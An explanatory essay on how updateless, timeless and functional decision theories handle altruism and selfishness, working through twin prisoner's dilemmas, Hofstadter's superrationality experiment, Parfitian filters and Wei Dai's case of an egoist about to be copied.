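# Altruism and selfishness in updateless and timeless decision theory

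## Deciding by policy, and where preferences about others enter

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Wei Dai devised updateless decision theory (UDT) and Eliezer Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory (TDT). Both took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. They start from the observation that the same decision procedure can run in several places, such as in two people who reason alike, in an agent and its copy, or in an agent and the mind of someone who predicts it accurately. An agent who follows either theory chooses as if it were fixing the procedure's output in all those places at once. A UDT agent also decides in advance what it will do in every situation it might face.

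Such agents raise three questions about altruism and selfishness. Can they divide their concern between themselves and others in any way, including caring only about themselves? What could justify one division over another? And does choosing this way make an agent act like its counterparts, or want what they want? A counterpart is another agent, or another possible version of the same agent, whose decision cannot vary independently of the agent's own. Acting alike is easy to confuse with wanting the same things, and distinguishing them requires some technical concepts.

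### Acts and policies

Most theories of rational choice share the idea of expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants that outcome. For each available act it multiplies the utilities by the probabilities of the outcomes, adds up the products, and takes the act with the highest sum. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the sum as

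EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed so far, and o ranges over the outcomes. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a after observing x.

Most of the controversy is over what the hooked arrow means. In causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory in academic philosophy, it stands for causal influence: the agent imagines changing its act and whatever the act causes, while holding everything else fixed. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it stands for ordinary conditional probability, so the agent prefers the act it would be gladdest to learn it had done. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce's remark that decision theories are not "competing theories of value" but differ over the standpoint from which to evaluate acts. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, had already described the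 dispute between CDT and EDT as one about probabilities and not at all about ends. U therefore comes from the agent, not from the decision theory.

A CDT agent first updates its probabilities on the observation x, then looks for the best act. The alternative is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might face. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrate the difference with a blackmail case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher can perfectly predict a rich trading program from its source code. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if quite sure that the program will pay.

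Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. The researcher would not release it against an agent whose policy is to refuse, so that agent loses nothing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even by the standards of CDT it is better to build an agent that refuses. But a CDT agent pays when the moment comes, even though it would have committed itself beforehand to refusing. They also argue more generally that an agent who selects policies can always select the one that amounts to updating on everything it sees, whereas an agent who updates cannot always imitate the best policy.

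### The updateless formalism

Benja Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, set out a stripped-down version of UDT that makes each ingredient explicit:

- a set of possible worlds w, each with a prior probability P(w), which is the agent's belief before it observes anything;
- a set of situations s in which the agent may have to decide, each one described by the information it would then have, memories included;
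- for every situation, a set of available actions;
- the policies π, each of which assigns one available action to every situation;
- an outcome o(w, π) for each pairing of a world with a policy, covering every feature of what happens that matters to the agent's final goals;
- a utility u for each outcome.

The agent adopts the policy that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · u(o(w, π))

and keeps to it whatever it observes. Only relative utilities count, since adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the best policy where it was. Observations play just one part: they select which line of the policy applies. They never change P(w), and no ingredient records which situations the agent actually experiences in which world.

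Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem by Gary Drescher that illustrates the formula. An agent faces two transparent boxes, A and B. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only B. Otherwise B is empty. The worlds are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". The situations are seeing B full and seeing B empty. In each situation the agent can take B alone or both boxes, so there are four policies. With dollars standing for utility, they compare as follows.

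| If B is full, take | If B is empty, take | Payoff if predictor right (0.99) | Payoff if predictor wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | both | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 990,010 |
| B alone | B alone | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| both | both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |
| both | B alone | 0 | 1,001,000 | 10,010 |

A UDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see that box B is full. Many philosophers find this perverse. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million dollars, but treats taking both boxes as the rational choice because it guarantees an extra $1,000. The two sides disagree about whether to judge an act's rationality by the success of a pattern of behaviour. They are not disagreeing about the agent's values, since the payoff table would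 look the same if all the money went to a hospital and the agent cared only about the hospital.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, as choosing one action at a time rather than a whole policy. The agent picks the response to its present observation that has the highest expected utility by the prior. Dai found that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between, and it knows each time which try it is on. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other try, pressing red looks best, so it can end up with $5. Dai fixed this in UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy in a single maximisation, as in Fallenstein's formula. Below, "UDT" means UDT 1.1.

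### One computation in many places

Choosing policies does not by itself give an agent everything UDT offers. Soares and Fallenstein change the blackmail case so that the researcher works from an earlier copy of the program's original source code. An agent who chooses policies but still thinks causally will believe it cannot influence that copy, so it will pay. It lacks the idea that its choice determines the result of a computation wherever that computation runs.

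Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. Someone who reads 56,088 on the Martian display knows at once what the Venusian display shows, though no signal has passed between them. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent think of its own decision in the same way, and choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". In his formula the agent picks the action A that maximises

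Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A ↪ O | rest of universe)

The phrase after the bar marks the main difference from UDT. A TDT agent still conditions on what it knows about the world, so it gives little or no weight to worlds that its observations have ruled out, whereas a UDT agent keeps every world at its prior weight. The two agents choose differently in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for a payment that benefits the agent only in the world where a coin landed the other way. According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, the theories also differ technically, since Yudkowsky built TDT on causal diagrams, while Dai preferred a form closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its own output.

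Yudkowsky and Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT) from this work, and LessWrong's page on TDT describes it as TDT's replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. An FDT agent imagines changes in everything that subjunctively depends on the output of its decision function. For simplicity, their paper formalises FDT over actions, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a formalisation over policies, which matters in certain problems with several agents and brings FDT close to UDT. "Logical decision theory" is a name for the whole family.

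All the theories in this family share an unsolved problem. A fixed computation has only one possible output, so to weigh its options the agent must imagine the computation returning something it does not return, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. The problem hardly matters for identical copies, but it does when agents merely resemble each other, because it is then unclear which of them count as counterparts. The link between agents need not be perfect, though. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will match one's action 90% of the time.

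### What the utility function may value

In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent is a program that holds a list of other programs, each a candidate description of the universe, and a utility function over their complete execution histories. The agent therefore ranks whole worlds, and its own fate is just one feature of them. It could want every person in those histories to flourish, or one particular person, or as many paperclips as possible. Dai also allows the value of events in one world to depend on events in another. The agent's preferences reduce to a probability for each world and a utility for what happens there only if its preferences about separate worlds are independent.

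A commenter on Fallenstein's post described a decider who values a good future only in worlds he inhabits, and suggested that the theory might need to bar selfish terms from the utility function, or to evaluate outcomes from behind a veil of ignorance about who the decider is. Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the definition of the problem and that "it's not the decision theory's job to constrain that". On this view, UDT does not prescribe altruism. The reply shows only that the maximisation itself allows any values that can be written as a utility function over outcomes, not that every set of values is stable or wise.

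A narrower kind of utility depends only on the agent's own perceptions. Suppose a mother wants her daughter to be safe. If her utility depends on what happens in the world, she will refuse a drug that makes her falsely believe her daughter is safe, because the danger matters whether or not she perceives it. If her utility depends only on her perceptions, she will value a convincing illusion just as much as a rescue. An agent with perception-based utility may still act kindly, because seeing other people happy may please it, but other people affect its utility only through what it perceives.

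Fallenstein considers whether an agent's values could bring updating back in, as one might expect perception-based utility to do. The utility function in question is an ordinary one, except that it assigns the same constant to every outcome in which nobody consciously experiences the present moment of decision. An agent with this function ignores the worlds that its observations exclude, and in counterfactual mugging it chooses exactly as if it had updated. The equivalence fails when the decision determines whether the agent is conscious at all, because the choice then depends on the size of the constant, in effect on how good or bad it is not to exist, and ordinary updating has no such number. Fallenstein also reports still caring about the real world when imagining being a mere unexperienced computation that could affect it.

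### "My country" and "me"

A perception-based utility function must also specify whose perceptions count. If it refers to "the woman in room 1", it still ranks worlds, and an exact duplicate in room 2 with the same function will work for the benefit of the woman in room 1. If it refers to "me", the two women want different things. A preference that refers to "me", "here" or "now" is called an indexical preference.

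Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". Their creeds are worded identically, but if they live in different countries they want different outcomes, and in a war between those countries each would hope for the other's defeat. Replacing "my country" with the country's name makes the disagreement visible, but then the two are no longer identical agents. Selfish copies are in the same position, since each has the preference "everything to me!" and wants the gain for herself. Copies devoted to an impersonal cause, or to the wellbeing of everyone equally, agree on which worlds are better.

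In the notation above, a world-based preference is a function u(o). An indexical preference is a function u(o, i), where i is the position from which someone evaluates the outcome, so it ranks worlds only once i has a value. This matters for a theory in which agents choose before they consider where they are. Fallenstein applies the formalism to groups of separate people, but only by assuming that they all have the same utility function. Dai, commenting on the same post, doubted that UDT is compatible with selfishness as people ordinarily feel it, because two copies of a UDT agent would share one set of weights for copy 1 and copy 2, while each copy of a selfish human would favour itself. He has examined this difficulty using three designs of selfish agent.

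### Cooperation and concern

In the formula, a link between two agents' decisions affects o(w, π), the outcome that follows from a policy, while concern for others affects u, the value of that outcome. Suppose that an agent can give up $1 so that a stranger receives $3, that the stranger faces the same choice in return, and that their decisions are not linked. An agent with self-regarding preferences values only how things go for itself, so it would lose $1 by giving and keeps the money. An agent with an altruistic preference gives each of the stranger's dollars a weight α for the stranger's own sake. It gains 3α − 1 by giving, so it gives whenever α is above one third.

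If the decisions are perfectly linked, whoever gives also receives, for a net gain of $2, so the self-regarding agent gives as readily as the altruist. A weaker link can be enough. If the stranger's choice matches the agent's with probability r, the self-regarding agent expects to do better by giving than by not giving whenever r is above two thirds. An observer who saw only the gifts between linked agents could not tell what α was, and would have to break the link and see whether the giving continued.

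Soares and Fallenstein make the same distinction when discussing the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, where each cooperates to get a higher payoff itself and does not care about the other's utility. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends the reasoning to agents with different values. An agent takes the others' values into account because doing so makes it more likely that they will do the same in return, so it has a reason to serve those values without adopting them.

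The line is harder to draw when the counterpart is a possible version of oneself. Demski and colleagues liken UDT to maximising utilitarian welfare across one's possible selves, since the agent accepts a loss in one world for a larger gain in another. The same formula can be read as a form of concern, with each self giving weight to the others' fortunes, or as a single agent's ordinary hedging, settled before it knew which world it was in.

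## The twin prisoner's dilemma: cooperation without concern for the other

A prisoner's dilemma played once between exact copies is the simplest case in which agents cooperate without caring about each other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker named it and added the story about prison sentences. Two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to "you".

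| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better for each player whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Suppose the players are exact copies who see the same things in their separate rooms, and each cares only about its own payoff. A CDT agent assigns some probability q to its copy cooperating, and holds q fixed while it compares its options. It expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so the agent defects whatever q is. The copy does the same, and each receives 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation here as "auspicious but not efficacious".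 Cooperating is good evidence that the copy cooperates too, but does not cause it to.

An agent who chooses a policy has only two outcomes to compare, because the same policy runs in both rooms. Cooperating gives it 3 and defecting gives it 1, so it cooperates without considering the copy's payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version with larger sums, in which their FDT agent cooperates because "I would be personally better off".

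Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, held instead that defecting is rational even if the two prisoners are certain to decide alike, because each does better than he would have by cooperating. He redescribed the dilemma so that each prisoner can take or leave $1,000, and receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves theirs. The other prisoner then plays the part of the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which is Drescher's puzzle with box B opaque.

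The central question is what "would have been" means. A CDT agent who is 99% sure that its copy will defect values cooperation at 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, although any copy that did cooperate would receive 3. Lewis would defend the figure of 0.03 because it holds the other copy's choice fixed. For an agent choosing a policy, that calculation puts 99% of the weight on an outcome that cannot happen, in which one copy cooperates while the other defects.

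### From superrationality to timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky took the idea of cooperating for one's own benefit from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), Hofstadter described a letter he had sent to twenty friends. He asked each for a single choice, C or D, which he would play against the choices of the other nineteen, for real dollars and with the payoffs above. He told them to get as much money as possible for themselves, without trying to beat the others. Each would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

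Hofstadter hoped that everyone would cooperate and expected that most would. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. A player who sees this knows that the choices will be all C or all D, and prefers the $57 from all C to the $19 from all D. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. He thought they should cooperate even if the others' answers were already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects 49 to 39 at the last moment revises her guess about what the other children wrote, without imagining that their answers have changed.

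Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators had reasons unconnected with the argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, and Chris Morgan had flipped a coin. Scott Buresh, one of the defectors, came closer to the argument. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and inferred that about a third of them would cooperate. Then he calculated his best reply to that and defected. Hofstadter objected that this last step treats one's own choice as independent of the others'. He agreed that players who regard their choices as independent should defect, because defecting then always earns more.

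The vote also counts against Hofstadter's argument, which works only if reason dictates a single answer and all the players find it. His friends were bright, but they did not all use the same method. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* requires only that the players make decisions about prisoner's dilemmas in the same way. They need not be full copies, and may differ in height or hair colour. The paper then assumes that two rational players will meet this condition. But people can agree that they are rational and still follow different procedures. Lewis, for example, reasoned as carefully as anyone, and he would have defected.

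Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality, but gives the link between two copies a more definite basis than shared rationality. They are linked because they run the same computation, whether or not that computation is rational. He therefore claims only that TDT agents can both cooperate in the one-shot dilemma "under certain circumstances".

Agents who share a policy need not perform the same act, since a policy can include rolling a die. Randomizing does not help in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter calculates that if both players independently cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p², which is highest when p is 1. But he also invented a game in which twenty people may each send in their name, and a billion dollars goes to the sender only if there is exactly one. If all twenty send their names or none do, nobody wins. Their best shared policy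 is for each to send a name with probability 1/20. This gives each a slightly less than 2% chance of winning, and one person can win even though all twenty follow the same policy.

### The True Prisoner's Dilemma

When the payoffs are in dollars, a player may cooperate out of kindness. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) calls the usual illustration of the dilemma fake for this reason. People cannot set aside their sense of fairness and sympathy on request, so many of them prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner, and the numbers in the table are not their real payoffs.

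Yudkowsky therefore proposed a case in which people have no reason to sympathise with the other player. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another universe. This agent feels neither pleasure nor pain, wants as many paperclips as possible in its own universe, and can make them from S. Each side has one chance to seize extra S, but seizing it destroys some of the total. If neither side does so, humanity saves two billion lives and the maximiser gains two paperclips. If both do, humanity saves one billion lives and the maximiser gains one paperclip. If only one side does, it gets three billion lives or three paperclips, and the other side gets nothing. Here people really do prefer the outcome in which only they seize extra S to the one in which neither side does.

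The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that payoffs are always supposed to include everything the players care about, including what happens to the other player. Yudkowsky's complaint was that students cannot absorb this from a table of dollars or prison years. The post does not settle what humanity should do, and when a commenter wrote "I agree: Defect!", Yudkowsky answered that he had not said he would defect. If the two decisions were perfectly linked, an agent choosing a policy for humanity would cooperate because two billion lives are better than one billion, while still placing no value on paperclips. The payoffs alone cannot be used to determine whether such different agents are linked at all.

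### When the other player only resembles you

Suppose that the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then yields 3 with probability p and otherwise nothing, while defecting yields 1 with probability p and otherwise 5:

EU(cooperate) = 3p

EU(defect) = p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 7p > 5, so p must be above 5/7, or about 71%. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In the True Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 3/4. In Lewis's version, where a thousand dollars is at stake against a million, the average reliability of the match only has to exceed 50.05%, so even a very poor replica is enough.

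The chance of a match may also depend on the choice. Let a be the probability that the other cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that the other defects if the agent does. With the original payoffs, the condition for cooperating becomes 3a + 4b > 5. Hofstadter's friends did not meet this condition. Each cooperator faced 5 cooperators among 19 opponents and each defector faced 13 defectors, so the sum was about 3.5. If the choices are independent, b equals 1 − a and the sum is 4 − a, which is always less than 5.

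Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should use p in this way. An EDT agent does, because p is an ordinary conditional probability and its source does not matter to the agent. Lewis derived his threshold from this kind of theory to find where it differs from his own. A CDT agent defects at every value of p.

An FDT agent uses p only to the extent that the match comes from what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, as when the other player runs the same procedure or has an accurate model of it. They illustrate this with an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking therefore smokes, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. By the same logic, if two strangers tend to match only because a shared gene inclines them towards one choice, an FDT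 agent should defect.

This changes what the agent has to estimate. Let s be the probability that the other player runs the agent's own procedure, and suppose that otherwise the other player's choice is independent, with a probability q of cooperating. If the players are linked, cooperating gains the agent 2, and if they are not, it costs 1 + q. An FDT agent therefore cooperates when

s > (1 + q) / (3 + q)

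If unlinked players cooperate half the time, s must be above 3/7. At s = 3/7, chance matches bring the overall matching rate to 5/7, so the EDT and FDT agents have the same threshold in this case.

### An altruist in the same game

An altruist may cooperate even when its decision isn't linked to the other player's. Suppose a CDT agent's utility is its own payoff plus w times the other player's. Against a cooperator, its utility is 3 + 3w if it cooperates and 5 if it defects, so it cooperates if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, its utility is 5w if it cooperates and 1 + w if it defects, so it cooperates if w is above 1/4.

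An altruist has more reason to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because it gives up 1 to provide 4 in the first case and gives up 2 to provide 3 in the second. At w = 1/2, it cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. Facing its own copy, such an agent has no stable choice, because expecting cooperation makes it defect and expecting defection makes it cooperate. It is indifferent only if it thinks the copy will cooperate with probability 2/3. If both copies cooperated that often, each would receive about 2.56 on average, less than the 3 that two selfish policy choosers receive.

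At w = 1 the conflict disappears, since both players then rank the outcomes by the total payoff. A commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed this out, and also calculated what would restore the dilemma for players who care half as much about the other as about themselves: a lone defector would have to gain 10 while the cooperator lost 5. Moderate altruism therefore removes some prisoner's dilemmas, but not those with large enough stakes.

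### A rock marked "cooperate"

One can test whether cooperation comes from a link between the two choices or from altruism by replacing the copy with a rock painted with the word "cooperate" and letting a stranger collect the rock's winnings. The rock's move does not depend on anyone's reasoning, so a selfish policy chooser defects to get 5 instead of 3, as Hofstadter's remark about independent choices implies. A CDT altruist who gives the stranger's payoff a weight w above 2/3 cooperates, so that the stranger receives 3 instead of nothing.

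A milder altruist also defects against this rock, so the test can miss concern for the other. A rock marked "defect" makes a better test. A selfish agent defects against it to get 1 rather than 0, while an agent with w above 1/4 cooperates, giving up that 1 so that the stranger gets 5.

| Agent | Exact copy | "Cooperate" rock | "Defect" rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, CDT | defects | defects | defects |
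| Selfish, policy chooser | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Altruist with w = 1/2, CDT | no stable choice | defects | cooperates |
| Altruist with w = 1/2, policy chooser | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Altruist with w = 1, CDT | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

The test works only if the rock is independent of the agent's choice. If the painter had predicted the agent's response and written "cooperate" only for agents who would cooperate on seeing it, the case would resemble Drescher's transparent boxes, and a selfish policy chooser would cooperate too.

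### Parental care and the Parfitian filter

Some of what people regard as altruism may be cooperation that self-interest produces through a link. SilasBarta's *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010) defends this idea, starting from a problem named after Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT agent would see no benefit in paying once she was safe, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver takes her to the city.

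Only travellers disposed to pay reach the city. SilasBarta calls this a Parfitian filter and argues that natural selection is another. Parents exist because their ancestors cared for their young, much as the traveller is in the city because she is someone who pays. Parental care has two possible explanations. On the preference explanation, parents value their children's welfare as well as their own. On the decision-rule explanation, parents value only their own welfare, but natural selection has given them a decision rule that takes non-causal links into account.

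SilasBarta prefers the decision-rule explanation because he thinks it assumes less. He argues that both explanations must assume that natural selection limits how parents decide, and that the preference explanation adds a separate concern for the child. He suggests that the love parents feel may be how acting on such a link feels from the inside. He also uses the idea to explain why people stick to a moral verdict after an experimenter has removed every bad consequence from the story. They may be responding to a reason that involves no future benefit, and so cannot name a consequence that supports their verdict. He answers *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* in the same way. A prisoner who does not want to betray a partner may have exactly the selfish payoffs in the table, along with a decision rule that survived natural selection.

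A commenter called Perplexed replied that ordinary decision theory is enough. Natural selection could have given people a more or less rational way of choosing and then adjusted what they want. On this view, parents want their children to do well, and the traveller pays because she dislikes breaking a promise. In the terms used above, the parent has a positive w for the child.

The preference explanation seems to me*—*

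though the commenters never settled the point*—*to need fewer assumptions. "Rules that survive natural selection" is a class of rules, and Perplexed pressed SilasBarta to say which one parents actually use. His answer was any rule that counts non-causal benefits equally with causal ones. Such a rule would still have to lead a selfish parent to feed her own child, and it would affect many other choices besides. A weight on the child's welfare adds one term to the utility function and leaves the parent's reasoning as it was. Another commenter guessed that evolution had taken this shortcut, with a "quick hack to the utility function" in place of a better decision theory.

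SilasBarta also held that behaviour cannot tell us which explanation is right, because the same act can come from different combinations of values and decision rules. That is true while the link holds, but when it does not, behaviour can separate the explanations, as in the example of the rocks. One commenter proposed a similar test. A selfish traveller pays the predictor who rescued her, but she would not pay "Nomega", a predictor who was never there. So if parents make sacrifices for their children even though their own parents made none for them, the preference explanation fits better.

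SilasBarta agreed that the first caring parent in a species could not have been acting on a link, and attributed its behaviour to a random change in psychology. He maintained that the decision rule was still the simpler explanation for its descendants' behaviour. But if a mutation can make the first parent care, its descendants can inherit that caring, and no special decision rule is needed to explain what they do.

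Care for other relatives is also a difficulty. Perplexed cited the biologist William Hamilton, who showed in 1964 that natural selection can also favour care for siblings, cousins, nephews and nieces. The comparison with the traveller fits an uncle poorly, because he exists thanks to his parents' care and need not owe anything to an uncle of his own. A preference that gives more weight to closer relatives covers both uncles and parents.

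The decision-rule explanation is more plausible for the traveller, who may pay the driver without caring whether the driver prospers. It could also describe a parent who values only her own welfare and looks after her child, but would stop if she learned that the link was broken.

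## The egoist about to be copied: can selfish preferences last?

Selfish copies do well in the twin prisoner's dilemma because neither can cooperate without the other doing so too. If only one copy has a choice, it gets nothing back for being generous. Dai described such a case in the comments on his 2011 post *Where do selfish values come from?*. An egoist, who cares only about its own pleasure, is about to enter a copying machine. Afterwards, one of the two copies can either take 1 unit of pleasure for itself or give 2 units to the other.

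Before copying, the egoist does not know which copy's pleasure it will feel. Suppose it thinks the chances are even. If the copy with the choice takes the unit, the egoist expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If that copy gives, the egoist expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, so it hopes the copy will give. After copying, the copy with the choice knows which one it is. It is just as selfish as before, but now taking gets it 1 and giving gets it 0, so it takes.

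The egoist can foresee this, and it does better if it first turns itself into an agent whose copies will give. It would sacrifice any amount below half a unit to make that change. The egoist is therefore not reflectively consistent, because a reflectively consistent agent would not choose to replace its own decision rule or preferences.

The egoist gains by becoming copy-altruistic, which means caring about its copies as much as itself, regardless of how it feels about everyone else. This gives it no reason to care more about strangers. If the 2 units were to go to a stranger, the egoist would want the chooser to take the 1 unit, both before and after copying.

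The argument requires the egoist to regard both copies as its own future. If it assigns probability p to waking up as the copy with the choice, it expects p from taking and 2(1 − p) from giving, so it prefers giving only when p is below 2/3. An egoist who is sure of waking up as the chooser has no reason to change. Setting p = 1/2 can also represent equal concern for two future people, and giving still comes out ahead, by 2 to 1. This reading answers the objection that p means nothing because both copies will exist and nothing is left to chance.

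If both copies faced the choice in identical rooms, they would be in the twins' position, and selfish policy choosers would give. In Dai's case the other copy makes no decision, so even a selfish TDT agent, which updates on being the chooser, would take the unit.

Dai was replying to a commenter who doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer and asked if there was any other objection to this kind of egoist. The copying case is harder to dismiss because the copy who would receive the 2 units actually exists.

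### Three designs of selfish agent

Dai wanted to explain how people come to care about themselves more than about others. A newborn's brain contains no detailed description of the person it belongs to, so it is unclear what a selfish preference could refer to. He considered three ways to design a selfish agent.

The agent might have a utility function over its own perceptions, like the mother who values a convincing illusion as much as her daughter's safety. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable process that could be producing its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

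Alternatively, the utility function might rank whole worlds and contain a description of the agent. The description would have to be detailed enough to single out the agent, and it would stay fixed from the agent's creation.

The agent in Dai's remaining design starts out caring about everyone, but whenever it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. By adulthood, its experience is so particular that it cares about hardly anyone else.

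These agents behave differently in the copying case. A fixed description appears twice in the table because it may fit both copies or only one.

| Utility function | Hopes before copying that the chooser will | The chooser then | Reason to change itself first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over its own perceptions | give | takes | yes |
| Narrows with each observation | give | takes | yes |
| Fixed description that fits both copies | give | gives | no |
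| Fixed description that fits only the chooser | take | takes | no |

Before it is copied, the narrowing agent cares about both copies because both will share every observation it has made so far. Once one copy sees that it has the choice, it stops caring about the other, which has not made that observation.

Dai's own evidence that these two designs are inconsistent was that both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Some commenters doubted this for AIXI because it is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so it can't find itself or a copy of itself in any of them. Dai replied with a simplified version that initially assigns probability ½ to each of two environments, one for each result of the coin flip. Once this agent learns the result, it becomes certain of one environment, and paying looks like a pure loss. The objection does make AIXI a poor example for the copying case,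 which needs an agent that can foresee its own copying. People can foresee it, and some may well have utility functions over their perceptions.

Only the agent with a fixed description is reflectively consistent, and Dai thought people cannot have started out that way. He suggested that they either have one of the unstable designs now or once had one and have since changed themselves into agents with a fixed description.

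Several commenters found selfishness less mysterious. One wrote that people naturally come to care about their own pleasures and pains because they are connected only to their own nervous systems and feel no one else's. Dai replied that this was his perception-based design and had the same instability. Another commenter, drawing on developmental psychology, wrote that an infant forms the concept of a person, applies it to itself and others, and learns concern for each at different rates. It ends up somewhat selfish because its own feelings affect it more strongly than other people's do. This is a believable account of where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't make selfishness stable. After copying, each copy would feel its own pleasures directly and the other's only indirectly, and their concerns would begin to diverge.

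Another suggestion was that people's values are not selfish, but that people unknowingly and falsely assume others' experiences are less real than their own. The copying case is a good test of this idea because the chooser remembers being the same person as the other copy a few minutes ago and can hardly doubt that the copy's pleasure is real. If the chooser still takes the 1 unit, a mistaken belief about other minds does not explain the choice.

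### What UDT excludes

UDT allows an agent to favor one copy over another. Suppose the agent's utility is *a* times the pleasure of copy 1 plus *b* times the pleasure of copy 2, where *a* and *b* are positive constants. A coin toss decides which copy chooses. Copy 1 takes if *a* is greater than 2*b*, and copy 2 takes if *b* is greater than 2*a*.

Let a be 3 and b be 1. Given the choice, copy 1 takes, because taking is worth 3 and giving is worth 2. Copy 2 gives, because giving is worth 6 and taking is worth 1. Both choices benefit copy 1, as the agent wanted before the copying. UDT can handle such an agent, even though the arrangement may seem unfair to copy 2.

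Ordinary selfish copies would both take the unit. No choice of a and b produces this, because a would have to be more than twice b and b more than twice a. The agent could instead have a fixed preference for whichever copy gets the choice, and then either copy would take the unit when given the choice. But the copy without the choice would have the same preference, so it would be pleased to see the other copy take the unit, and a selfish copy would not be.

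According to Dai, a UDT agent need not value all its copies equally, but the weights it gives them can't change with what it observes. This rules out a preference that covers both copies at first and then shifts to "me" when the agent learns which copy it is.

This exclusion comes from the form of the theory, and Dai does not treat it as an argument against selfishness. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he puts indexical values at the top of a list of open problems. He writes that UDT "solves" the problem (the quotation marks are his) by implicitly assuming that agents don't have such values. People do seem to have them, and UDT provides no guidance on what to do with them.

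### Pointing at oneself

One reply to Dai was that a selfish person's goals do not need to describe that person, because a pointer is enough. A computer can store a number that marks a position in one of its files. The number marks different data if someone copies it to another computer, but the same data if someone moves the whole machine across the room. A person's goals could similarly refer to whoever has this brain.

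This is a good answer to the puzzle about newborns, but it doesn't help the egoist at the copying machine. The machine duplicates the pointer along with everything around it, and each pointer then refers to a different person. The egoist could find out beforehand what its pointer refers to and write down a description. One comment on the post mentions memories and accounts of past behaviour as sources, and in principle these could supply any amount of detail. But the egoist would still have to decide whether that fixed description covers one copy or both. "Whoever has this brain" worked while there was only one brain, but it doesn't determine which copies count after the duplication.

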